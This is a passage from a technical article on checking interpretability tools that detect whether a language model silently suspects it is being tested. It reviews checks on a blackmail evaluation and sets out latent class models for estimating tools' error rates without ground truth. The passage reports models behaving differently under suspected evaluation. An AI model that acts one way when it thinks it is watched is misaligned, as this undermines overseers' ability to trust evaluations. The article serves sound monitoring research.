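The training data doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the activations, so it is good evidence of where the behaviour came from. It is weaker evidence for what the descriptions suggested, that the model believed its user was Russian, because a model trained on such examples might switch languages without any belief about the user.

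The researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how sparse autoencoder features influence an output, for another finding. They had rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of 491, but Opus used it and reported 491 without comment. The descriptions suggested that Opus had already worked out the answer. The graph contained features for numbers ending in 91 from before the calculator's result, and these influenced the output more than the feature for 92. The two tools were trained differently, so they won't necessarily make the same errors. But the researchers also found that sparse autoencoder features generally supported the descriptions even when many specific claims were false, so agreement with these features can support a description's theme without confirming its details.

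A third check used part of the tool. The instructions to Opus rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Opus's own activations. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The check was not independent of the tool, because the model that turns text back into activations was trained together with the one that writes the descriptions. But it measured Opus's behaviour, which might not have changed. The original behaviour was fragile and apparently did not recur through Anthropic's public interface.

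#### The checks on test awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for the blackmail finding, so they varied conditions that should affect the model's belief and checked whether the tool's results changed as expected.

- **Tests against real use.** The tool flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.
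- **Steering.** The researchers added a direction associated with being tested to the activations, or subtracted it. The flag rate rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations.
- **Realistic rewriting.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The flag rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were within the range of chance.

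The 5% cutoff is uncertain because the exact 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 50 is 0.5% to 13.7%. A rate slightly above 5% might therefore be no higher than the rate in real use. Both flagged coding sessions were about designing evaluations, which suggests that the tool sometimes responds to the topic.

The steering result was partly guaranteed, because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the tool reads. It shows that the tool can detect the direction when someone adds it. The other two checks changed the text and presumably also the model's belief, so a tool that responded only to how much a transcript looked like a test could have passed both.

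The checks also all depend on Claude models. An earlier Claude model wrote the summaries used to start the tool's training, and the tool began as a copy of the model it describes. Claude rewrote the prompts, and a separate Claude grader judged whether they had become more realistic. If Claude models make the same mistake about what a test looks like, that mistake could affect all of these steps.

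On the blackmail evaluation, the tool flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that read only what the model had written, so it must have missed some in which the model had stated its suspicion. The researchers attribute this to the tool reading only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, but that doesn't explain why its descriptions failed to mention a suspicion even right next to where the model had written one.

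Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the tool can detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested, but recommend using it to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested. The comparisons support that use better than they support judging a single transcript. A stronger check would distinguish the model's belief that it is being tested from the prompt's resemblance to a test. For example, an evaluator could give the model a chemistry question in exam format from a student who is clearly revising, and a casual message that the model has good reason to think is staged. A tool that tracks the belief should flag the casual message but not the exam question.

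## Estimating error rates without any reference: latent class models

A latent class model finds the error rates and prevalence that best explain how often each combination of the tools' results occurs. ("Latent" refers to the true status of each transcript, which nobody observes.)

The main assumption is conditional independence, which means that among transcripts with the same true status, one tool's errors don't help predict the other's. If that holds, any association between the tools' flags must arise because both respond to the model's awareness, so its strength carries information about their accuracy. Two tools and one set of transcripts aren't enough to determine that accuracy, because the same association could come from accurate tools when awareness is rare or from mediocre tools when it is common.

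### Two tools and two populations

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that adding a second population with a different prevalence solves the problem. In each population, the results fall into four groups: both tools flag, only A flags, only B flags, and neither flags. The four counts add up to a known total, so each population provides three independent frequencies, and two populations provide six. This matches the number of unknowns, which are the sensitivity and specificity of each tool and the prevalence in each population.

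The design assumes that each tool has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, that the tools' errors are conditionally independent, and that the tools are better than chance. The following counts are invented.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 227 | 121 |
| Only A flags | 153 | 219 |
| Only B flags | 83 | 109 |
| Neither flags | 537 | 1,551 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 |

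Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two prevalences, and *J* for a tool's sensitivity + specificity − 1. *J* is the difference between the tool's flag rate on aware transcripts and its flag rate on unaware ones, so it is 0 for a useless tool and 1 for a perfect one. The calculation has five steps:

1. A flags 38% of population 1 and 17% of population 2, and B flags 31% and 11.5%. Only the prevalence differs between the populations, so each gap equals (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *J*. This gives (*p*₁ − *p*₂)*J*_A = 0.21 and (*p*₁ − *p*₂)*J*_B = 0.195.
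2. In each population, the covariance of the two tools' results is the share that both flag minus the product of their flag rates. It is 0.227 − 0.38 × 0.31 = 0.1092 in population 1 and 0.0605 − 0.17 × 0.115 = 0.04095 in population 2. Under conditional independence, it equals *p*(1 − *p*)*J*_A*J*_B.
3. The product of the two gaps in step 1 is 0.04095, which equals (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²*J*_A*J*_B. Dividing each covariance by this product cancels the tools' accuracy and leaves *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)² = 2.67 and *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)² = 1.
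4. These two equations have two solutions. The prevalences are either 40% and 10%, or 60% and 90%.
5. With the first solution, *J*_A = 0.21/0.3 = 0.70 and *J*_B = 0.195/0.3 = 0.65. A's false-alarm rate is 0.38 − 0.4 × 0.70 = 10%, so its specificity is 90% and its sensitivity is 10% + 70% = 80%. The same calculation gives B a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%.

The second solution gives A a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 20%, and B 5% and 30%. It is the first solution with the labels "aware" and "unaware" swapped, so it fits the data exactly as well, and collecting more transcripts would never rule it out. To exclude it, the evaluator needs outside evidence that at least one of the tools flags aware transcripts more often than unaware ones. Negative controls and planted cases can usually provide this evidence.

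Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had shown up in a bacterial culture, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. These rates are close to the estimates, but the check isn't fully independent because the 362 patients came from the same sanatorium study.

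The example was also easy, because the populations were so different that a much cruder method gave similar results. Hui and Walter treated the Mantoux test as perfect and estimated the Tine test's false-alarm rate from the school district (1.7%) and its miss rate from the sanatorium (3.4%). The full model gave 1.6% and 3.1%. An evaluator with trustworthy negative controls and planted cases is in a similar position and hardly needs a latent class model. The model is useful for natural transcripts, where no group is nearly all aware or nearly all unaware.

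### Three tools and one population

A third tool can replace the second population. Three tools produce eight combinations of results and therefore seven independent frequencies, which matches the number of unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and one prevalence). Pepe and Janes (2005) derived the solution in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*.

Each pair of tools has a covariance of *p*(1 − *p*) times the two tools' values of *J*. Multiplying A's two covariances and dividing by the third cancels the other tools:

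*p*(1 − *p*)*J*_A² = cov(A, B) × cov(A, C) / cov(B, C).

A therefore looks accurate if it is strongly associated with B and C compared with how strongly they are associated with each other. To separate *J*_A from the prevalence, the evaluator needs the three-way moment. Score each flag as 1 and each non-flag as 0, subtract each tool's flag rate from its score, multiply the three results for each transcript, and average over all transcripts. Under conditional independence, this average equals *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)*J*_A*J*_B*J*_C. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the three covariances leaves a number that depends only on prevalence:

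*V* = (1 − 2*p*) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)], so *p* = ½ [1 − *V* / √(*V*² + 4)].

Taking the positive square root again assumes that the tools are better than chance.

Suppose the evaluator runs a third tool, C, with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, on population 1. The covariances would be 0.1092 for A and B, 0.084 for A and C, and 0.078 for B and C, and the three-way moment would be 0.01092. These values give *V* = 0.408 and *p* = 40%. For A, 0.1092 × 0.084 / 0.078 = 0.1176, and dividing by 0.4 × 0.6 gives *J*_A² = 0.49, so *J*_A is again 0.70.

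Pepe and Janes derived these formulas to criticise the method. A model with seven unknowns can usually fit seven frequencies exactly, so a good fit is no evidence that the assumptions hold. When they tried the model on three hearing tests for which they knew who was impaired, it put the prevalence of impairment at 54% instead of 42%, because the tests' errors overlapped. They also object that the model does not define the condition. It estimates how well the tools detect whatever they all respond to, and for test awareness that could be a reaction to exam format. They caution strongly against using the method with only three tests.

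A fourth tool gives 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, which leaves six to check the fit. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, warn that this check may have little power and that a poor fit doesn't show which assumption failed.

*Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014) reviewed 64 medical studies that used these models and found that 28% reported nothing that would let a reader check the model's assumptions or performance.

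### Fitting the model

Random variation in real counts can push the formulas to impossible values, such as a negative error rate, and there is no simple formula when frequencies outnumber unknowns. Researchers therefore usually fit the model by computer. One common method is expectation-maximisation, or EM, which Dawid and Skene used in 1979 on the ratings of five anaesthetists who had judged the same patients' fitness for surgery. It works like this:

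1. Guess the prevalences and error rates.
2. For each combination of results, use the guesses to calculate the probability that such a transcript is aware.
3. Treat those probabilities as fractional labels, and recalculate the prevalences and error rates from them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

We can return to the two-population counts and start with guesses of 30% and 10% for the prevalences, and 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity for both tools. Under these guesses, a transcript in population 1 has a 95% chance of being aware if both tools flag it, 50% if only one does, and 4.5% if neither does. Adding these chances over all the transcripts in population 1 gives 359 aware transcripts, so the new prevalence estimate is 36%. After this first round, the estimated sensitivities are 80% and 70%, and the estimated specificities are 89% and 94%. With further rounds,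 all six estimates converge to the exact solution. Starting from guesses that are worse than chance would lead to the mirror solution instead.

The fitted model also gives a probability for each transcript.

| Result | Chance of being aware, population 1 | Chance of being aware, population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 98.7% | 92.6% |
| Only A flags | 62.7% | 21.9% |
| Only B flags | 67.5% | 25.7% |
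| Neither flags | 4.5% | 0.8% |

The other common approach is Bayesian. The researcher gives each unknown a prior, a probability distribution describing what they believed before seeing the counts, and the software combines the priors with the data. The priors can come from earlier tests. For instance, if a tool flagged 3 of 60 negative controls, a reasonable prior for its specificity would put 95% of the probability between about 86% and 98%. If its measured sensitivity on planted cases ranged from 15% to 85%, the prior for sensitivity would have to be much wider.

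Priors make it possible to fit a model with more unknowns than frequencies, such as one for two tools in one population, which has five unknowns and three frequencies. But the priors then determine part of the answer, no matter how many transcripts there are. If the controls were easier than natural transcripts, a narrow prior based on them would bias every other estimate too. The evaluator should refit the model with different priors and report how far the estimates move.

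### Latent class models of AI judges

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an application of latent class models to interpretability tools. The closest uses are on language models that grade text. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested latent class models on a task with human labels, judging whether answers to reasoning questions are correct. Seven open-weight language models rated each of 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. The answers came from an easier and a harder set, which makes 42 combinations of judge, prompt and set.

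The standard model treats the ten ratings as conditionally independent tests. In all 42 combinations, its 95% interval for the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers missed the value from the human labels, and it underestimated the total error rate. A judge that misreads an answer tends to misread it every time, and the independence assumption makes this consistency look like accuracy. On the easier set, ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. Anyone who runs an activation oracle ten times on the same transcript and treats the results as independent tests could make the same mistake.

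Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter that lets a judge's chance of accepting an answer vary between items, even among right answers or among wrong ones. The new intervals contained the human-label value in 31 of the 35 combinations where the judge was better than chance. They were also far wider, averaging 53 percentage points on the easier set, compared with 4 for the standard model. Estimating the extra parameter also requires at least five ratings per item, compared with three for the standard model.

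The fitted probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better when *J* was large. Their average AUROC was 0.96 when *J* was above 0.8 and 0.48 when it was below 0.2. The ranking was worse than chance in the seven combinations where *J* was zero or negative, all of which involved judges with no reference answer to compare with. Even a judge with a positive *J* can be nearly useless. Under one prompt, for example, the smallest model accepted 79% of wrong answers and only a slightly higher share of right ones.

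Revealing 10% of the true labels improved the estimates of prevalence but not the classification of the remaining items. The average error in estimated prevalence fell from 12 percentage points to 3 where the judge was better than chance, and from 27 to 4 elsewhere. Zhang and Martinez acknowledge that these figures overstate the benefit, because they chose the labelled items to match the overall prevalence.

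Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, use human labels from the start. Their Bayesian model estimates each automated judge's sensitivity and specificity while allowing for errors by the human annotators. They also surveyed research on measuring language models' uncertainty and found that only 14 of the 61 papers that used automated judges had checked those judges against people. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) estimates how reliable a panel of judges is on each item when there are no true labels.

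### Would the assumptions hold for interpretability tools?

Safety evaluations and real use can supply two populations with different prevalences, but their transcripts also differ in format, length and topic, all of which can change a tool's error rates. A probe trained on test-like transcripts may miss more cases in real conversations or raise more false alarms there.

Suppose population 1 comes from evaluations and population 2 from real use, and A's error rates differ between them. B's true error rates are the same in both populations, and the true prevalences are still 40% and 10%. The table shows what the two-population model would estimate from a very large sample.

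| Estimate | A's error rates constant | A's sensitivity is 50% in real use | A's specificity is 80% in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's sensitivity and specificity | 80%, 90% | 86%, 90% | 80%, 78% |
| B's sensitivity and specificity | 70%, 95% | 70%, 92% | 99%, 95% |
| Prevalences | 40%, 10% | 37%, 5% | 28%, 7% |

In the middle case, the model estimates A's sensitivity at 86%, although the true value is 80% in one population and 50% in the other. In the last case, a ten-point drop in A's specificity makes B appear to find nearly every aware transcript when it finds only 70% of them. Every estimate is plausible and the model fits the counts perfectly, so the evaluator could not tell from the results that anything was wrong.

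These errors don't follow a simple rule. In simulations, *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) found that when a test's sensitivity differs between populations, the estimated sensitivity can be biased towards the true sensitivity in the population with the higher prevalence, where most of the cases are. The middle column shows that the estimate can also overshoot that value.

A better design would use populations that differ in prevalence but otherwise look alike, such as the same office scenarios with and without one implausible detail. Even then, the detail might make the model's suspicion stronger as well as more common, and strong suspicion is probably easier to detect. Walter and Irwig describe the same problem with a test for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. Where more people have the parasite, infections also tend to be heavier, so the test misses fewer of them.

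With three tools, a more thorough solution is to fit each population separately and see whether the error rates differ. Another is to build the variation into the model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes an AI judge's true- and false-positive rates in the estimate and has a version that lets the judge's performance vary between parts of the data. Before using either method, an evaluator can look for drift in cases with known labels by testing a probe on a category left out of its training data. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) does this with types of error, because surface features such as digits and length partly revealed its probe's labels.

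Conditional independence is also doubtful, since tools that read the same activations may make the same mistakes. Even the assumption that the tools are better than chance may fail, since the best of Donnelly and colleagues' probes did little better than guessing on some awareness tests. If A's *J* were exactly zero, A's flag rate would be the same in both populations and its results would have no association with B's, so the model would have no unique solution. If A were slightly better than chance, a unique solution would exist in principle, but small random variations in the counts would change it greatly.

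### How many cases are enough?

In the original illustration, with 3,000 transcripts and every assumption satisfied, the estimate of A's sensitivity would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the evaluator knew the true status of all 3,000, the margin would be about 3 points. The margin is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in prevalence between the populations multiplied by B's *J*, so the method works best when that difference is large and B is accurate.

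*Chapter 15 Sample size*, from a course on latent class models for diagnostic tests, gives an example with two tests that both have 90% sensitivity and specificity. Estimating one test's accuracy to within 10 points takes 14,356 individuals if the prevalences are 10% and 20%, but only 218 if they are 10% and 70%.

Test awareness may be rare in real use. If the tools had the error rates in the illustration but the prevalences were 10% and 1%, an evaluator would need nearly 13,000 transcripts, half from each population, to estimate A's sensitivity to within 10 points. Weaker tools require even more. *Sample size to validate a diagnostic test*, from the documentation for the statistics package epiR, gives an example with two tests for a bacterial infection in cattle. The tests have sensitivities of 35% and 53%, and the populations have prevalences of about 9% and 20%. Estimating the tests' error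 rates to within 5 points takes 63,887 cattle.

Even with a third tool, these models still need large samples. Walter and Irwig fitted the three-observer model to the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had checked the X-rays for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The readers' estimated miss rates were 24%, 36% and 25%, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. Only about 5% of the men had the condition, so fewer than a hundred men provided nearly all the information about missed cases.

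When a claim is about a whole model, such as whether it has a hidden objective, each model counts as one case. With AuditBench's 56 models in place of the illustration's 3,000 transcripts, and everything else unchanged, the margin of error for A's sensitivity would be about 53 percentage points either way. The true uncertainty would be larger because the models share only 14 behaviours, and extra runs on each model would hardly reduce it. With a few dozen models, it makes more sense to plant the behaviour in some of them and count the tool's errors directly.

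## Finding and allowing for errors that tools share

A latent class model attributes any agreement between the tools beyond chance to the target condition, which is a mistake if they agree for some other reason. Suppose three tools respond only to test-like formatting, such as lettered answer options. In this invented example, the formatting appears in 30% of transcripts, equally often whether or not the model under study suspects a test. Each tool flags 90% of transcripts with the formatting and 5% of those without it, and the tools' flags are otherwise independent.

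Fitting the three-tool latent class model would give a prevalence of 30%, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity for every tool. Those figures are correct for detecting the formatting. For detecting test awareness, each tool's sensitivity is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5% = 30.5% and its specificity is 69.5%. The two add up to 100%, so the tools are no better than chance. If all three flag a transcript, the fitted model gives a 99.96% probability of awareness. The true probability is the same as for any other transcript, which might be 1%.

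Adding a fourth tool of the same kind would give the evaluator extra frequencies for checking the fit, but the check would show a perfect fit. Even controls and planted cases could mislead. If the negative controls were casual chats, the tools would flag 5% of them, which matches the estimated specificity of 95%. If the planted cases used benchmark questions, the tools would flag 90% of them, which matches the estimated sensitivity. To expose the problem, the evaluator would need controls that have the formatting but no suspicion, or planted cases that have suspicion but no formatting.

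### Measuring the overlap

Vacek showed in 1985 how to describe such overlap with covariances. For tools A and B, let *c*₁ be the share of aware transcripts that both flag, minus the share they would both flag if their errors were independent. Let *c*₀ be the same difference among unaware transcripts. The table shows how *c*₁ affects the results on aware transcripts if A's sensitivity is 80% and B's is 70%.

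| Result | Probability | *c*₁ = −0.06 | *c*₁ = 0 | *c*₁ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | Se_A Se_B + *c*₁ | 50% | 56% | 70% |
| Only A flags | Se_A (1 − Se_B) − *c*₁ | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| Only B flags | (1 − Se_A) Se_B − *c*₁ | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Neither flags | (1 − Se_A)(1 − Se_B) + *c*₁ | 0% | 6% | 20% |

No probability can be negative, so the covariance has limits. As Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, set out, the upper limits are

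*c*₁ ≤ min(Se_A, Se_B) − Se_A Se_B and *c*₀ ≤ min(Sp_A, Sp_B) − Sp_A Sp_B.

The lower limit for *c*₁ is −(1 − Se_A)(1 − Se_B) when the sensitivities add up to more than 100%. The same rule gives the lower limit for *c*₀, with specificities in place of sensitivities. With specificities of 90% and 95%, *c*₀ can be as high as 0.045. At that value, 5% of unaware transcripts are flagged by both tools, ten times as many as if the tools' errors were independent.

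Most researchers consider only positive covariances. According to Subtil and colleagues, these arise when tests work in similar ways or all detect severe cases more easily than mild ones, but the covariance can be negative if tests detect different subgroups of patients. Likewise, a probe that detects suspicion about exam questions and an oracle that detects suspicion about staged emails would have a negative *c*₁.

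### One set of counts, many answers

The two-population design gives six frequencies for six unknowns. Adding *c*₁ and *c*₀ makes eight unknowns, even if each covariance is the same in both populations, so many different answers fit the same counts perfectly. The next table gives five of these answers for the 3,000 invented transcripts from the earlier two-population illustration. The second column shows the covariance as a correlation between the tools' errors.

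| Assumption | Correlation | A's sensitivity and specificity | B's sensitivity and specificity | Prevalences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 80%, 90% | 70%, 95% | 40%, 10% |
| Shared false alarms, *c*₀ = 0.02 | 0.22 | 80%, 87% | 70%, 92% | 37%, 6% |
| Shared false alarms, *c*₀ = 0.041 | 0.34 | 80%, 83% | 70%, 88.5% | 33%, 0% |
| Shared misses, *c*₁ = 0.05 | 0.23 | 71%, 90% | 62%, 95% | 46%, 11% |
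| Shared misses, *c*₁ = 0.10 | 0.40 | 57%, 90% | 49%, 95% | 59%, 15% |

In the third row, population 2 contains no aware transcripts. Both tools flagged 121 of its transcripts, and under the independence model each of these had a 92.6% chance of being aware, but a correlation of 0.34 between the tools' false alarms is enough to explain all 121. In the last row, B misses half of the aware transcripts instead of 30%. More transcripts of the same kind would narrow the margin of error around each row but wouldn't show which row is right.

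With three tools, shared errors can also make the wrong tool look worst. Suppose C has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity and errs independently, while A and B have covariances of *c*₁ = 0.05 and *c*₀ = 0.02. The formulas for three tools and one population then give these estimates:

| Tool | True sensitivity and specificity | Estimated sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, 90% | 87%, 93% |
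| B | 70%, 95% | 77%, 98% |
| C | 60%, 90% | 57%, 87% |

The formulas count the extra agreement between A and B as accuracy, and C looks worse because it doesn't share their mistakes. An evaluator who dropped the tool with the lowest estimates would lose C, the only independent tool.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Medical researchers often make the independence assumption anyway, as in 61% of the applications covered by *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard*. With four or more tests, they can check how well the model fits or use a model that allows for dependence, but neither reliably solves the problem.

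One way to model dependence is a random-effects model, which gives each patient a hidden score, such as the severity of the disease, that raises or lowers the chance of a positive result on every test. Another is a finite mixture model, which assumes that every test is right about some clear-cut patients and that errors on the rest are independent. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that choosing the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With only a few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which form is right. *Latent Class Analysis* (Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues, 2021), a study of tests for schistosomiasis, summarises later work as finding it very difficult to tell which form is right with ten or fewer tests.

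Several models can also agree on a wrong answer. Koukounari and colleagues simulated five tests on 250 people, 8% of whom had the disease, with errors that followed a random-effects model. The independence model, the random-effects model and the finite mixture model gave similar estimates, but their average errors in sensitivity ranged from 40 percentage points too low to 20 too high. In two of the simulated datasets, the random-effects model put the prevalence at 12.3% and 37.5%. Since it was the correct model, those errors came from too little information rather than a wrong assumption. The models also fitted poorly in this setting, which would have given a careful researcher some warning.

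Often there is no such warning. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations based on three real studies. At the sample sizes typical of such studies, goodness-of-fit tests often missed violations of independence large enough to matter. The standard versions of these tests were also unreliable when many combinations of results were rare. A parametric bootstrap, which repeatedly simulates data from the fitted model to see how much misfit chance alone produces, worked better.

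One version of a goodness-of-fit test can reject a model that another version does not. Koukounari and colleagues had results from five diagnostic tests on 258 children in Uganda, and only 17 of the 32 possible combinations of results occurred. The standard version of the goodness-of-fit test rejected the independence model, but the bootstrap version did not (p = 0.125). The bootstrap version also did not reject either of the models with dependence, although they gave different estimates of a urine test's specificity (81% and 88%).

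#### A third group that the model leaves out

Dependence can also arise because there are more than two kinds of case. Schofield, Maze and colleagues (2021) studied this with rapid tests for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, in Tanzania. When they fitted a two-group model to data with additional hidden groups, they found substantial bias, and goodness-of-fit checks could not routinely detect the extra groups.

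Transcripts in which a model recognises an exam question without suspecting that anyone is evaluating it could form such a group. Suppose that 10% of transcripts involve real suspicion, 20% involve only this recognition, and 70% involve neither. Suppose also that each of three tools flags 90% of the first group, 40% of the second and 3% of the third, independently within each group.

| | True value for real suspicion | Estimate from a two-group model |
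|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 19% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 77% |
| Specificity | 89% | 94% |

The estimated prevalence is almost twice the true prevalence. The estimates also don't describe the broader condition of suspicion or recognition, since its prevalence is 30%. Even with a fourth tool of the same kind and 200 transcripts, a goodness-of-fit test at the 5% level would have at best about a one-in-three chance of detecting the extra group.

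#### When the bias is small

Shared errors don't always matter much. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated two tests that both depend on an unmeasured characteristic of the patient. Ignoring the dependence generally caused little bias when the characteristic had a moderate effect, and adding a covariance term worked well when there was bias. The largest possible covariance came from a yes-or-no characteristic with a very strong effect on both tests, like formatting in the opening illustration.

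If a share *f* of transcripts has such a characteristic, and it raises the two tools' flag rates by *d*_A and *d*_B, the covariance is

*f*(1 − *f*) × *d*_A × *d*_B.

In the opening illustration, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.15. If the formatting raised each flag rate by 10 points instead of 85, it would be only 0.002.

This is less reassuring when the target condition is rare. Suppose 1% of transcripts involve awareness, tool A has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and tool B has 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Awareness then produces a covariance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.0045 between their results. Formatting that raised each tool's flag rate by 15 points would produce as much. A moderate effect could therefore double the association that the model uses to estimate accuracy.

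### Why interpretability tools err together

Interpretability tools often share parts, data or even developers, and each shared ingredient can produce errors on the same transcripts.

| What the tools share | How it produces shared errors |
|---|---|
| Activations from the same layer | If the model represents its suspicion at another layer, every tool misses it |
| A sparse autoencoder's dictionary | If the dictionary has no entry for being tested, every tool that uses it misses the suspicion |
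| The language model that writes or grades descriptions | It reads the same ambiguous description as suspicion each time |
| Training data | Several tools learn the same format or phrase from the same example prompts |
| Development cases | Researchers tune every tool to the same few planted models and overlook the same natural cases |
| A target model trained to hide the behaviour | The training weakens the signs that all the tools rely on |

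Shared misses are the most serious of these errors for safety, because an evaluator may be reassured when several tools flag nothing. Three tools that each have 80% sensitivity would all miss only 0.8% of aware transcripts if their misses were independent, but 20% if their misses always coincided.

Using a different language model as a grader may help less than one would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers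 and architectures differed. An evaluator who replaces a weak grader with a strong one from another company may therefore get more accurate grades that are no more independent. The study used questions with known answers, so the overlap on judgements about a model's internal states could be higher or lower.

### Looking for overlap where the answer is known

Negative controls and planted cases have known answers, so the evaluator can tabulate the tools' errors on them. Suppose tool A wrongly flags 6 of 60 negative controls and tool B wrongly flags 3. If their errors were independent, they would have 0.3 flags in common on average, and the chance that all three of B's flags would be among A's six would be about 1 in 1,700.

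Larger samples can also give an estimate of *c*₀. Two tools with specificities of 90% and 95% would both flag two or three of 500 controls if their errors were independent, but 12 or 13 if *c*₀ were 0.02.

The controls need to vary in whatever might cause the shared errors. In the opening illustration, the three tools err independently within the transcripts that have the formatting and within those that don't, so the dependence appears only when the two kinds are mixed. A control set of only casual chats would not reveal this dependence, however large it was. Planted cases likewise need to vary in how faint the suspicion is, because shared misses may be much more common when it is faint.

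*The Expected Parameter Change (EPC) for Local Dependence Assessment* (Oberski and Vermunt, 2018) describes a measure that can be used on natural transcripts to look for pairs of tools that share errors. For each pair, it estimates how large the dependence would be, and in which direction, if the model allowed for it. Oberski and Vermunt applied it to medical experts' ratings of X-rays, among other data. The measure relies on misfit between the model and the observed frequencies, so it would find nothing in the opening illustration, where the independence model fits perfectly.

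### Choosing tools that fail for different reasons

The most direct remedy is to use tools with different weaknesses, but identifying such tools requires an argument about how each one works. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), the journal version of Pepe and Janes's critique, concludes that assumptions about dependence need careful justification, based partly on a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of the mechanisms that produce the test results.

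*Different latent class models were used and evaluated* (Asselineau, Paye and colleagues, 2018) analyses results from 623 patients tested for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. The tests were a bacterial culture, a DNA test and three immunoenzymatic tests, which all use antibodies to detect the bacteria. The model whose assumptions were best met allowed for shared errors among the three immunoenzymatic tests. An evaluator could similarly group tools that use the same dictionary or grader and allow for dependence within each group, but would still have to assume that the groups are independent of each other.

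For the blackmail transcript, a more varied set might consist of a probe, a reader who sees only the transcript, and an experiment that removes the suspicious details and measures the change in behaviour. These share few technical parts, but they also measure different things. The more tools differ, the more independent their errors may be, but the less plausible it is that one yes-or-no condition explains all their results. This is again the problem of the missing third group. Evaluators also have few tools to choose from, and the most independent one may be too inaccurate to add much.

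### Stating the assumed dependence

Dendukuri and Joseph allowed for shared errors with only two tools. They reanalysed a study of 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada tested for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. A stool examination was positive for 40 people (25%) and a blood test for 125 (77%). Their model had seven unknowns, including two covariances between the tests' errors, but there were only three frequencies to estimate them from, so they needed informative priors on at least four of the unknowns. They took priors for both tests' sensitivity and specificity from earlier studies and specialists' opinions, and treated every possible positive value of the covariances as equally likely.

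| Assumption about shared errors | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 76% (95% interval 52% to 91%) |
| Unknown covariances | 85% (54% to 99%) |
| Covariances at their maximum | 91% |

A random-effects version gave an estimated prevalence of 82% when the dependence was unknown and 95% when it was set to the maximum. This estimate rose with the assumed dependence, whereas shared false alarms lowered the estimate in the two-population table, so an evaluator can't apply a standard correction.

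When Dendukuri and Joseph replaced the prior for the blood test's specificity with a pessimistic one (35% to 70%), the interval for prevalence ran from 53% to 99%. With an optimistic one (70% to 100%), it ran from 76% to 99%. Two researchers with different priors can therefore reach different conclusions from the same data without either making a mistake. The data did support the weaker conclusion that at least half of the refugees were infected under all of these priors.

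Interpretability evaluators have less experience to draw on, so a range of results will often reflect their uncertainty better than a single prior. They can fit the model with several values of *c*₀ and *c*₁, from zero to the largest that seems plausible, and report which conclusions hold throughout. In the two-population table, awareness is more common in population 1 in every row, but not every row supports the claim that population 2 contains any aware transcripts.

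### Finding the truth for some of the cases

The most effective remedy is to establish the truth for some natural cases. In their 2008 follow-up, Albert and Dodd combined patients who had a gold-standard result with the larger number who did not. The US National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* reports that even a small percentage of gold-standard results made the estimates insensitive to the form of dependence that Albert and Dodd assumed.

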